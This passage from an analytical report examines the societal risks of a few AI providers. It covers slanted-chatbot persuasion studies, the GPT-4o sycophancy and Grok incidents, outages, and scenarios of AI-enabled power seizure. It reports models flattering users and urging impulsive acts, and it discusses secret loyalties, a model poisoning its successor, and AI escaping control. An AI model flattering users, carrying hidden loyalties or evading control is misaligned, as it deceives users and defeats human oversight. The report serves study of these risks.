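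Hackenburg and colleagues point out that if rival campaigns all rely on the same few models, the suppliers gain influence over all of them. A supplier could decide which positions its models will argue for, even if every campaign has equal access to the models.

### A slanted chatbot in everyday use

Researchers paid the people in these studies to talk about politics. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested what happens when people choose their own topics. They built a chatbot with the usual features, such as web search and voice, and paid 3,160 American voters to use it.

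After four weeks, the researchers changed the chatbot's instructions for some participants. For the next eight weeks, it argued against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The other participants used an unmodified chatbot, and some of them had a single openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

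| | Hidden slant for eight weeks | One openly persuasive conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in opinion, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift in support for a payment of $1,500 a month | 1 point | 21 points |
| Margin of error for that support | –1.6 to 3.7 points | 16.9 to 24.9 points |
| Typical number of words about basic income per conversation | 54 | 212 |

The open conversation had about ten times the effect of the hidden slant when both effects are expressed in standard deviations, which measure how widely people's answers vary.

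The hidden slant seldom had a chance to influence participants, even though the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings for it. The chatbot brought up basic income in about 3.4 per cent of conversations, and 40 per cent of the participants with the slanted version never encountered the subject.

Persuasive conversations were rare, but that does not fully explain the small effect. Participants whose earlier conversations offered the most openings for persuasion later had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest, but they changed their minds no more. By contrast, *The “multiple exposure effect” (MEE)*, a 2025 paper from Epstein's group, argues that repeated exposure to similarly biased content causes larger and larger shifts. Passing remarks, such as one about basic income in a conversation about household budgets, may be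 too weak for their effects to accumulate.

The table probably overstates the lasting difference between the two treatments, because Velez and colleagues measured the effect of the open conversation as soon as it ended. If that effect faded as much as the effects in the 2026 study of expert persuaders, about 3 of the 21 points would remain several months later.

The slanted chatbot also had more influence when people discussed the topic it was slanted on. In a separate test, Velez and colleagues paid participants to talk to the chatbot about social media, and gave some of them a version that favoured social media. Their opinions shifted by 0.17 standard deviations, and 0.10 of that shift remained three weeks later. A slant could therefore matter more if people choose to ask assistants about politics more often.

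A determined company might shift opinions more than the researchers did. It could train a model to persuade instead of only changing its instructions, and its users would not know that they were in a study. But opinions on basic income were also easy to shift, because few Americans have firm views on it.

### Style and ideas

An assistant can make people's work more alike without favouring any opinion. In a 2024 study, Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser let some short-story writers get ideas from AI. Readers rated the stories written with AI help as better, but those stories were more alike than the ones written without it.

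*AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024) found that Indian writers who used AI suggestions described Indian festivals and foods in more generic or exotic terms, according to a summary in *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024). *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) compared people's own words with AI-assisted text that they had edited and approved, and found that the assistance changed readers' impressions of the writers and their views.

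Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, model what happens when many people keep writing with the same AI. In one version, a writer's style settles at

$$p = (1-\lambda)r + \lambda q$$

where r is the style the writer prefers, q is the AI's style, and λ is the weight the writer gives to the AI.

Suppose Ana prefers formal wording in 10 per cent of her sentences and Ben in 50 per cent, while the AI uses it in 40 per cent. If both give the AI a weight of 0.75, Ana ends up at 32.5 per cent and Ben at 42.5 per cent. The gap between them shrinks from 40 percentage points to 10.

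If the developer keeps retraining the AI on what Ana and Ben write, the AI's style drifts to the average of their preferences, 30 per cent, and they end up at 25 and 35. Their shared style has changed, but the gap between them is still 10 points. More variety can survive if each person has a personal version of the AI that learns mainly from that person's writing, so one company could serve everyone without making them all sound the same.

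The model also resembles the hiring problem, in which each firm chose sensibly but the firms ended up worse off as a group. Each writer benefits from clear, standard prose but ignores what others lose when a distinctive voice disappears, so writers may conform more than is good for the group. Thejaswi and colleagues tested the model only on simulated writers, so it doesn't show how much weight real people give to an AI's style.

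People can use similar wording without thinking alike. Burtch (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, looked for both kinds of similarity in 61,565 programs submitted to 285 contests on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions. Everyone in a contest works on the same problem, which makes the programs easy to compare.

Burtch's simplest example is the random seed, a number that programmers set so that a program's random choices come out the same each time. Almost any number will do, but many programmers choose 42, a joke from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. Among programs that set a seed, the share using 42 rose from about 42 per cent when ChatGPT came out in November 2022 to 92 per cent by May 2026.

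Burtch then compared the literal text of the programs, such as variable names, and used an AI model to compare their approaches. The text became more alike after ChatGPT's release, but Burtch found no clear change in the approaches. The result also held among people who had competed before ChatGPT existed, so an influx of beginners does not explain it.

A likely reason is that programmers choose the method themselves and leave the details to the assistant. If so, approaches could also converge once people let AI agents decide how to solve the whole problem. Kaggle also rewards people for beating their rivals, so they have a reason to try something different, while an office worker writing a routine report may have none.

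The evidence is less settled for approaches than for wording. On one of Burtch's two measures, the margin of error for approaches includes a decline as fast as the one in wording. Contests with more signs of AI-written code also had slightly more similar approaches, though the link was about half as strong as for wording.

### From a laboratory effect to a whole society

A shift of 1 point would be hard to notice in a group of friends. Among 100 million users of one assistant, it would mean a million more people on one side of an issue. In general, the change in the number of supporters is

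$$\text{change} = \sum_k N_k \times b_k$$

where N is the number of people who use assistant k and b is the average shift that its slant causes. The value of b is positive for a slant towards one side and negative for a slant towards the other.

With several assistants, some of the shifts can cancel out. A single assistant that has 100 million users and pushes opinion by 1 point always produces a net change of a million people. Suppose instead that four assistants have 25 million users each, and each is independently and equally likely to push opinion by 1 point in either direction. There is a 37.5 per cent chance that the shifts cancel completely, a 50 per cent chance of a net change of half a million people, and a 12.5 per cent chance that all four push the same way and the net change is a million.

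Competition helps less if rival assistants share a slant, as they might if their developers train them on similar text. It is hard to establish how similar rival models are because, as Jo and colleagues showed, the answer depends on what one compares them with. A shared slant need not be deliberate, since a model may favour some opinions by accident, as Jakesch and colleagues note.

| Case with 100 million users | Extra supporters |
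|---|---|
| One assistant shifts opinion by 1 point on average | 1 million |
| Two equally popular assistants have equal and opposite slants | 0 |
| One assistant shifts opinion by 1 point, and other messages win back 0.6 points | 400,000 |
| 2 per cent of users have an openly persuasive conversation that shifts opinion by 21 points | 420,000 |
| The same conversations, several months later | About 60,000 |

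Multiplying a small effect by a large population also multiplies the uncertainty. The field experiment's estimate of 1 point corresponds to a million people, but the margin of error runs from 1.6 million in the opposite direction to 3.7 million in the intended one.

Laboratory effects apply only to people who have the conversation, so estimates for the whole population must be scaled by the share who do. The 2 per cent in the table is an assumption, and the real share could be lower for any one issue. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that about 0.5 per cent of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026, weeks before the midterm elections, concerned elections or voting. People who raise politics also tend to be interested in it already, which makes them harder to persuade. Some may even move the other way. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven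 Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), with 336 participants, found signs that people with extreme views became more entrenched when a chatbot disagreed with them.

Opinions also drift back, though an assistant that people use every day can keep renewing its influence. Suppose a slanted assistant shifts opinion by half a point each month and people keep 40 per cent of the previous month's total shift. The total then levels off at 0.5 / (1 – 0.4), or about 0.8 points. Weekly surveys in the field experiment showed no clear growth in the shift over eight weeks.

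People who use an assistant also hear from friends, journalists and candidates, whose messages compete with the assistant's. The small shifts in the Indian election suggest that this competition limits how much a biased search ranking can sway voters. Epstein and Li argue that nobody can counteract a bias in the dominant search engine, whereas a campaign can answer a rival's advertisement with its own. Opponents indeed cannot rewrite the search results, but they can reach voters in other ways.

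Users may also notice the slant. Participants who used the slanted chatbot rated it as more biased than others rated the normal one, and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. In a competitive market, a company that slanted its assistant to gain a million supporters could lose many customers. A dominant company would risk less, especially if its users had years of memories stored in the assistant and no good alternative.

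## Incidents in which one provider's failure or decision reached many users

In April 2025, OpenAI accidentally released a version of ChatGPT that flattered its users. The product had 500 million weekly users at the time, far more people than any persuasion experiment has reached. OpenAI reversed the change within days, but its customers had no say in the change or the reversal. People who rely on one provider also have no say when it cuts them off, goes bankrupt or breaks down.

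### Updates that reach everyone at once

The faulty update was to GPT-4o, which was ChatGPT's default model at the time. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

When OpenAI rewards a model's answers during training, it combines several signals, such as whether an answer is correct and whether it is safe. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users sometimes favor answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believes the new signal helped weaken the one that had limited flattery. Changes to how the model used memory and recent data may have contributed too, though each had looked beneficial when tested separately.

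The new version did well in automated tests before its release, and the small group of users who tried it liked it, perhaps because it flattered them. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, so it had to weigh their impressions against the positive results, and it decided to release the model.

OpenAI began rolling out the flattering version of GPT‑4o on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Some people therefore used the flattering model for up to five days. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports 500 million weekly users, but neither of the company's accounts of the incident estimates how many people were harmed.

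A small trial can miss a rare harm that matters at this scale. If an update led one user in 100,000 to do something dangerous, it would affect 5,000 people out of 500 million. A trial with 10,000 users would have about a 10 per cent chance of including at least one of them.

Users who noticed the flattery could switch to another chatbot or tell ChatGPT to be blunter. A business that ran an open-weight model on its own servers would not have received an update it hadn't chosen. But central control also let OpenAI restore the old version for everyone in a day, whereas a fault in a downloaded model lasts until each user installs a fix.

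xAI's Grok misbehaved twice in 2025 because of changes to its instructions, which a company can alter in minutes without retraining anything. In May, Grok began to bring up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa when people on the social network X asked it about other subjects. xAI said that someone had changed the instructions without authorisation to make Grok give a particular response on a political topic. The company promised to publish Grok's instructions and to have staff monitor its answers around the clock.

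In July, Grok posted antisemitic remarks and praised Hitler. xAI blamed outdated code that was active for 16 hours and made Grok prone to echo the posts it was answering, including extremist ones. The company said the underlying model was not at fault.

Both explanations come from the company responsible. The changes were easy to notice because Grok was replying in public. A chatbot that slanted its private answers slightly might go unnoticed for much longer.

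### When a provider or a government cuts the connection

In September 2025, Anthropic stopped serving companies majority-owned by businesses from China or other countries where it does not sell its models. The rule applied wherever the customer operated, so a software company in Singapore could lose access to Claude because of who owned its parent company. Anthropic cited legal and security risks and did not say how many customers were affected. Those customers could switch to Chinese open-weight models, which were somewhat less capable but could not be withdrawn by an American company.

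Five months later, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The Department of War had wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic had refused to lift its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic went to court. OpenAI made its own agreement with the department, which led many people to delete ChatGPT.

The order gave the department six months to phase out Claude, which suggests that the department had built the model deeply into its work, even though rival models of similar quality were on sale. The dispute also shows that a large enough customer can have power over its provider, because it can threaten the provider's business.

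Access can also be limited from the start, as when Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations in April 2026.

### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character.AI lets people create and talk to chatbots with invented personalities. Its maker filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, according to the court notice in *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). The service had more than 20 million monthly users, according to a filing by state attorneys general cited in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026).

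The dispute over Character.AI concerned the company's proposal to sell users' conversations along with the platform, which kept running. Hong (2026), in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*, reported that the sale covered more than 21 million American accounts, including 2.1 million registered to minors. Children had told chatbots posing as therapists and doctors about self-harm and suicidal thoughts. The data also included internet addresses and the risk scores that Character.AI had assigned to users it flagged.

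The first bidder for the platform, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, offered $10 million. It was formed one day before Character.AI selected its bid, and Character.AI asked the court to keep the name of the bidder's financial backer confidential. The proposed contract did not limit how the buyer could use or share users' conversations. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*, noted that Character.AI's privacy promises to users would end when the sale closed.

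Attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia objected. They argued that Character.AI had promised not to sell users' data and that bankruptcy did not release the company from consumer protection law. They asked the court to exclude children's chats and other sensitive information from any sale.

Smirks and Pangs won the auction in early December with a bid of over $32 million. The company says in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that conversations will move with the platform so that people can keep their characters and chat histories, but that accounts belonging to users under 18 will not transfer. The court was due to consider the sale on 7 and 8 December.

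The exclusion may be narrower than the states asked for. They objected to the sale of chats that people "created when they were minors", which would include conversations a 19-year-old had at 16. The company's promise, as worded, covers the accounts of people who are under 18 now. It may also miss children who gave a false age when they signed up.

Another chatbot could imitate a favourite character, but it would not have the shared history with the user. A buyer can offer continuity only by taking the conversations, which are the data users would least like a stranger to own. Users would lose that history if the court ordered its deletion, which makes the privacy problem harder to solve. The court could still attach conditions to the use of the conversations, or let users choose between transfer and deletion.

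### Outages

Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud company, had a failure on 19 and 20 October 2025 that lasted fourteen and a half hours. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces it to DynamoDB, a database service, at the company's data centres in Northern Virginia.

Software finds DynamoDB by looking up its address in the internet's directory system. AWS runs three independent copies of the program that updates these addresses, so that the others can carry on if one fails. That night one copy was unusually slow. While it was still installing an old set of addresses, a second copy installed a newer set and began deleting outdated ones. The slow copy then overwrote the new addresses with its old ones, which the second copy deleted as outdated. This left DynamoDB with no address, and the automation could not repair the directory entry.

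The backups caused the failure by interfering with each other. Spare copies protect less well against a flaw in their shared design than against the breakdown of a single copy.

Engineers restored the addresses after about two and a half hours, but by then the system that starts new virtual servers had lost contact with many of the physical machines it managed. It was overwhelmed when it tried to reconnect to them all, and AWS had no established procedure for recovering it. Later, automatic health checks wrongly registered network delays as equipment failures and took working machines out of service.

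AWS does not say how many people the outage affected. According to heise's *AWS Outage*, the messaging service Signal was crippled for hours, and Amazon's own video and music streaming also failed. Servers that were already running kept working, and customers with copies of their databases in other regions could still reach those copies, though they lagged behind the originals.

The failure also affected some customers outside Virginia. For about an hour and a half, users of one AWS data service could not log in with a common type of account in any region, because the software checked their details in Virginia. The support centre switched to another region as planned, but then blocked legitimate customers. InfoQ (2025) describes the debate that followed about spreading systems over several regions or leaving the public cloud. Both options cost money every month but help only during rare failures.

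AI services fail in similar ways, usually for a shorter time. On 25 July 2026, people in the United States, Europe, India, Japan and elsewhere could not log in to ChatGPT, send requests or see their past conversations. Prokerala's *ChatGPT hit by global outage, over 1,500 users report issues* cites 1,535 complaints to the outage tracker Downdetector at about 3 p.m. Indian time. Slížek's *ChatGPT měl celosvětový výpadek, trval více než hodinu* reports that the outage lasted more than an hour. Complaints are a poor measure of how many people lost access, since most people who find a chatbot down don't report it.

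The widest documented AI outage of 2026 came on 3 September, when three of the largest American services, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, failed at once. Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, noted that outages of one service are common but that it is unusual for all three to go down together. People also reported trouble with Google's Gemini, which Google had not confirmed. Tiwari (2026), in *Global AI Blackout*, counted more than 35,000 complaints about ChatGPT in the United States and 2,800 in India.

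| Service on 3 September 2026 | How long the trouble lasted | Company's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 2 hours 57 minutes | An infrastructure problem |
| Grok | About three and a half hours for some services | An outage at a data centre in Memphis |
| ChatGPT | 34 minutes, with a second period of errors later | A routing error |

Pulsetic's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026), a copy of Anthropic's notice, gives the length of Claude's outage. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) gives the other details.

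Claude and Grok may have failed for the same reason. SpaceXAI, which runs Grok, apologised to its "impacted compute partners" for the Memphis outage, and Anthropic is one of its customers. Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, reported that Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month for that data centre, which is in Memphis. But neither company has said that the Memphis outage caused Claude's trouble, and SpaceX has other data centres. OpenAI's routing error has no known connection to either outage. CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* leaves open whether the timing was a coincidence or due to an unidentified shared dependency.

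A customer who pays for Claude and keeps Grok as a backup could lose both in one power failure if both services run on machines in the same city. Renting computing capacity to Claude's developer also gives SpaceX leverage over a rival. *SpaceX对外出租AI算力内幕曝光* (凤凰网科技, 2026), a Chinese news article that draws on Bloomberg, reports that Elon Musk has said SpaceX may take the capacity back, with notice, if computing power becomes very scarce.

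Some outages last longer but affect fewer requests. In March 2026 a network problem raised error rates for two Claude models for 9 hours and 46 minutes, according to Anthropic's notice, reproduced in *Elevated error rates on Opus 4.6* (2026). Many requests probably still went through, perhaps after a retry. A person drafting an email would hardly notice an occasional retry, but an automated system that needed 50 successful requests in a row might fail repeatedly. If 5 per cent of requests failed independently and the system never retried, it would complete all 50 only about 8 per cent of the time.

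### How often providers fail

Outage.Report's *Is ChatGPT down?* recorded 22 ChatGPT incidents in the year to 3 September 2026, totalling about 22.5 hours of disruption, or about 0.26 per cent of the year. The site detects incidents from complaints, so it can miss faults at quiet times and count partial ones as outages.

If Claude and ChatGPT failed equally often, for about an hour each time, and independently of each other, their outages would overlap about once every nine years, for half an hour on average. On 3 September they overlapped for roughly 34 minutes. One such event cannot establish a common cause, because it could be a coincidence or outages may cluster at busy times of day. But it suggests that customers should check what their backup depends on before they trust the nine-year figure.

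Nobody has a comparable count of harmful updates, withdrawals or bankruptcies. The known cases are also biased toward large failures and large providers. AWS commits to a public report only when an event has a broad and significant effect, so its smaller failures have no similar record. A regional chatbot company could be down for a week without making the news. These cases therefore don't show that large providers are less reliable than small ones.

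Large providers may well be more reliable, because they can afford spare equipment and engineers on call at night. Whether customers are better off sharing one large provider depends partly on whether it matters that they all lose service at once. Imagine that one provider serves 100 million people and is down for 20 hours a year. If ten smaller providers served 10 million people each and were each down for 40 hours a year, people would lose twice as much time in total, but a single failure would affect only a tenth of them. The single provider is clearly better for homework help, but the ten might be better for hospitals, since a hospital whose system fails can send patients to another only if that hospital's system is still working.

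The ten providers would also need separate infrastructure. If they all rented servers from the same data centre, customers would have the longer outages of small providers, and a failure at the data centre would still cut them all off at once, as a large provider's failure would.

### What supervisors say about dependence

A single point of failure is a part whose breakdown stops everything that depends on it. In 2025, the International AI Safety Report warned of such a point in finance and healthcare. Financial supervisors are better placed to find these points because they can require banks to disclose their suppliers.

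The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, listed dependence on a few outside providers among the main risks of AI in finance in November 2024. In a survey that the Bank of England and Britain's Financial Conduct Authority published that month, the three most common suppliers in each category made up 73 per cent of the cloud providers that financial firms named, 44 per cent of the model providers and 33 per cent of the data providers. By this measure, dependence was greatest in the cloud layer, where the AWS failure began. The survey did not measure how long firms could manage without a supplier.

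The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act, in force since January 2025, requires financial firms to keep a register of their technology suppliers, report major incidents and plan how they would leave a supplier that supports a critical function. It also lets European supervisors inspect the most important suppliers. Their first list of these, from November 2025, had 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft but not OpenAI or Anthropic. If a bank rents a model through one of the listed clouds, supervisors can examine the servers the model runs on, but they have no equivalent power over a developer's decision to change how the model behaves.

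## Scenarios in which control of AI becomes political power

Some researchers worry that the people who control the most capable AI could use it to escape the laws, elections and rivals that normally limit them. Nobody has done this yet, so they rely on scenarios, which are step-by-step accounts of how it could happen.

### What a scenario can establish

A scenario divides an outcome into steps and gives a reason why each could follow from the last. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that every step needs its own evidence. Proof that AI makes surveillance cheaper, for example, is not proof that a government will use surveillance to abolish elections, or that nobody could restore them later.

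A good scenario can show that an outcome is possible under certain assumptions and where someone could intervene to prevent it, but not how likely it is. Extra detail makes a scenario more vivid but less probable. If a scenario has five steps, and each has an 80 per cent chance of following from the one before, the whole sequence has about a 33 per cent chance. But several scenarios can lead to the same outcome, so ruling out one does not rule out the outcome.

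Much of the disagreement depends on how powerful AI will become and whether people will control it. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) sorts experts into three camps. The "dominance" camp expects the first builder of superintelligent AI to keep control of it and overpower everyone else. The "extinction" camp expects equally fast progress but thinks the AI will escape control. The "replacement" camp expects AI to take over many human tasks without letting anyone overpower the rest.

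A company that set out to dominate the world would need AI that was both extremely powerful and obedient, while a ruler who already had an army might need much less from AI.

### Rulers who need fewer people

Even a dictator needs soldiers, police and officials, and any of them can refuse an order, leak a plan or join a rebellion. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that loyal AI could remove this check by doing these people's work. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar raised the same concern that year.

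A ruler could gain a lot from automating only some positions. Suppose an illegal order needs the cooperation of 50 commanders, each of whom has a 95 per cent chance of obeying. If they decide independently, the chance that all 50 obey is only 8 per cent. If obedient machines replace 40 of them, the chance that the remaining ten all obey is 60 per cent. Real commanders watch what the others do, and a plot may survive a few refusals, so the numbers only illustrate the direction of the effect.

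Automation also replaces many soldiers' separate decisions about an order with a single model's, so a thousand drones running that model will probably all obey or all refuse. This could strengthen the check on a ruler if the developer had trained the model to refuse unlawful orders. That check would depend largely on who can change the model's training or instructions. Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of War was about whether a developer can keep such limits when a government objects.

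Surveillance has already partly changed in this way. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) describes a dramatic fall in the cost and labour of mass surveillance. A government that can search millions of messages automatically has fewer informers to recruit and keep loyal, but it still needs police officers to make arrests.

MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that a cyberattack might let the attacker take command of an automated army, rather than just disable it. The attacker might be a foreign enemy, an insider or someone at the company that built the system.

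### Exclusive access to the strongest systems

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar also warned about a small group that has far better AI than anyone else. Courts, legislatures and rival companies can check such a group only if they understand what it is doing in time to respond. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, argues that these checks work only while nobody can "vastly out-think and out-execute the others".

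Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI matches expert researchers at today's running costs, a single frontier developer's computing power could support the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, while the leading companies now employ thousands. Because companies use new systems internally before releasing them, their executives could direct some of this labour towards political ends before outsiders knew it existed.

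Employees are one safeguard against this, but they are becoming less involved in the work. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that the share of its research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 to 26 per cent between March and August 2026. If fewer people take part in a project, fewer can object to it or report it.

Exclusive access may not last long. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, though nobody outside the companies can compare them with unreleased models. A group with a temporary advantage would have to turn it into lasting control before others caught up.

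Limited access can also have a good purpose. Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview so that selected organisations could secure their software before attackers had similar tools. Such a restriction is poor evidence of a plot, but it becomes more worrying if nobody outside those organisations can see how they use the system.

### AI with a hidden loyalty

An AI system could appear to serve the public while favouring a small group in a few important decisions. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar call this a secret loyalty. It differs from open control by a ruler because the officials who adopt the system would not know whom it really served.

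The unauthorised change to Grok's instructions in May 2025 was a similar but cruder case. A preference that a model acquired in training and that affected only rare decisions would be harder to detect than Grok's public remarks. The incident is evidence that one insider can alter a widely used system, but not that anyone could hide a change long enough to take power.

Hidden loyalties could also spread if AI helps to build its successors. Chan and colleagues worry that a model with its own goals could "poison" the development of the next one. A loyalty that someone planted might pass on in the same way. Having several outside auditors test the models separately would make this harder, since a plotter would have to deceive all of them.

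A person or small group that replaces people with AI to seize power also removes the people who could notice if the AI stopped obeying. The attempt could therefore end with no human in charge.

### Growth that outpaces every rival

A country could also dominate others without force if its economy grew much faster than theirs. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that if the American economy had grown by 1.5 per cent a year from 1950 to 2020, instead of about 3 per cent, it would now be roughly the size of Germany's.

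They expect AI to make much larger gaps possible once it can run factories as well as design products. In their example, a $100,000 robot that works almost around the clock does the work of five people who each earn $50,000 a year. Even with running costs of $25,000 a year, the robot pays for itself in less than six months, and its owner can then buy another.

As with AI research, a leader on the same path as its rival pulls further ahead in relative terms only if growth keeps accelerating. MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate this with an economy whose size at time t is

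$$E(t) = e^{t^2}$$

If the leader is c units of time ahead on the same path, it is larger than the follower by a factor of

$$R = e^{2ct+c^2}$$

| Time | Growth of the follower's economy since the start | Leader's relative size with a head start of 1 unit | Leader's relative size with a head start of 0.1 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 2.7 times | 1.01 times |
| 1 | 2.7-fold | 20 times | 1.2 times |
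| 2 | 55-fold | 148 times | 1.5 times |

Accelerating growth widens small leads, but it may take enormous growth to turn one into dominance. MacAskill and Moorhouse use a head start of one unit to show how a small lead can become a huge one, but their leader starts out 2.7 times as large as its rival. A leader that starts only 1 per cent ahead is just 1.5 times as large after the follower's economy has grown 55-fold.

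A leader could speed this up by claiming resources before others could use them. It might buy up rare minerals and sites for power stations, file patents on an unprecedented scale, or build solar farms at sea and in space. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to the expansion of Russia, which increased its territory 50-fold between the mid-1500s and 1900, partly because it had better weapons than its neighbours, and still holds most of that land.

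Wealth of this kind gives a country power over other countries, but a company's wealth remains subject to its government as long as the government can tax it. A company would gain political power if it became so important that no government dared to tax it, or if it could move its industry beyond any government's reach.

### How people could lose influence without a coup

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a slower route in which nobody seizes power. Economies, states and cultures serve people's interests as well as they do partly because people vote and choose what to buy. The paper argues that the need for human work may matter even more, though this is easy to overlook because no society has ever done without human work.

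In the United States, about 60 per cent of national income goes to workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy. Companies make what ordinary people want largely because those people earn money. If AI did most of the work, more income would go to the owners of AI and other capital, and companies would have less reason to serve everyone else. A company that kept humans in charge of decisions might lose to a rival that used AI to decide faster. People would also have less reason to train for jobs they expected AI to take, so employers would turn to AI sooner.

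A government funded by taxes on its people's work has a reason to educate them and keep their cooperation. Kulveit and colleagues compare a future state funded by taxes on AI to today's rentier states, which get much of their income from sources such as oil. Rentier governments need their citizens less and can use the money to keep powerful groups loyal. The outcome is not inevitable, since Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one.

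The argument about culture is more speculative. In the past, an idea that badly harmed the people who held it tended to disappear along with their community. If AI systems write and recommend most of what people read, harmful ideas could survive regardless of what happens to the communities that hold them.

Kulveit and colleagues see an early sign of this in "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users shared transcripts of their conversations with Sydney, which entered the training data of later models, and other companies' models can now imitate it after a few lines of instruction. The harm was small, but the pattern spread partly because models could reproduce it easily.

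Kulveit and colleagues think that when the state tries to correct the economy, or voters try to correct the state, they can move the problem elsewhere. For example, if people lose their wages to AI and the government replaces those wages with a basic income, people have money again but less influence, because they now depend on a government that no longer needs their taxes.

People could lose their say over where society goes even as they grow richer, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, they lose that say and also struggle to meet basic needs, perhaps because businesses run by AI outbid them for land and energy.

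The change could begin while people still have their jobs. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, suggests that workers will first compete with teams that combine people and AI. If those teams do better even when their work poorly reflects their members' values, important work could drift away from what people want long before AI works alone.

### Who ends up in charge

After a coup, others know which person or group is in charge and would have to be removed. If one country outgrows the rest, its government and the owners of its industry gain the most. Gradual disempowerment may leave nobody in charge. Ministers and company directors would keep their titles, but they might be unable to overrule their AI systems without losing ground to rivals who also used them.

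*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out that the total amount of control is not fixed. A government can gain control at the people's expense, but both can also lose it at the same time.

The fast and slow routes could also combine. A state that had gradually automated its army and civil service would be easier to seize, because a plotter would need to win over fewer people. A ruler who took power with AI might come to rely on its advice so heavily that they decided little themselves.

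### The objections

Political power also requires soldiers, territory, law and some public acceptance. A company with the best AI still keeps its data centres in a country whose police can enter them and whose courts can freeze its bank accounts. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that a leading company might build an automated army very quickly. But it could do so only after AI had transformed manufacturing, and the factories involved would be hard to hide.

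This objection is much weaker when applied to a head of government, who already has an army, a territory and authority over officials. AI would only have to replace the people likely to refuse orders. A sitting government therefore seems better placed than a company to seize power in this way, although a company might be its accomplice.

Public acceptance is harder to automate. Kulveit and colleagues note that even basic tasks such as collecting taxes depend on most people complying voluntarily. AI propaganda might not secure that compliance. Velez and colleagues tested a hidden slant for eight weeks, and it moved opinion by only about 1 point. A regime could rely on cheaper surveillance and force instead, but it would still have to remain stable internally, and Amadori and colleagues doubt that even the winner of an AI race could be sure of that.

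Organisations may also adopt AI too slowly for anyone to gain overwhelming power. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that the use of AI in safety-critical fields lags decades behind its invention. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026) that the speed at which people and organisations change will limit transformation more than AI's capabilities will. They see institutions as a source of stability, though in need of serious reform, and expect highly capable models to remain widely available. If they are right about availability, no small group will have exclusive access for long.

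Slow adoption across the economy is less reassuring if a coup requires only an army and a security service to adopt AI. Kulveit and colleagues expect military rivalry to push governments to adopt AI faster. The US Department of War, for example, had already built Claude into its work. But a model that summarises documents gives a ruler far less independence from people than one that commands troops. Slow adoption would delay gradual disempowerment but not necessarily prevent it.

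The speed of AI research is also in dispute. Kapoor and colleagues had AI agents carry out open-ended research projects, and expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. Chan and colleagues cite an automated system whose paper passed peer review at a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference. The two results are compatible because workshops usually have lower standards than the conferences that host them. Neither result is evidence that AI can already run a whole research programme on its own.

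*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that the slow scenarios all assume uninterrupted technological progress. A war, a financial crash or a political backlash could interrupt that progress, and a process that takes decades leaves more time for such events to occur.

Sienicki and Sienicki object that many of these arguments infer catastrophe or permanent disempowerment from concentrated control of AI without explaining how the control becomes harmful and why attempts to correct it fail. People who delegate decisions to AI may still be able to overrule or replace it. Sienicki and Sienicki do not consider wide access automatically safe either, because powerful systems in many hands are harder to monitor.

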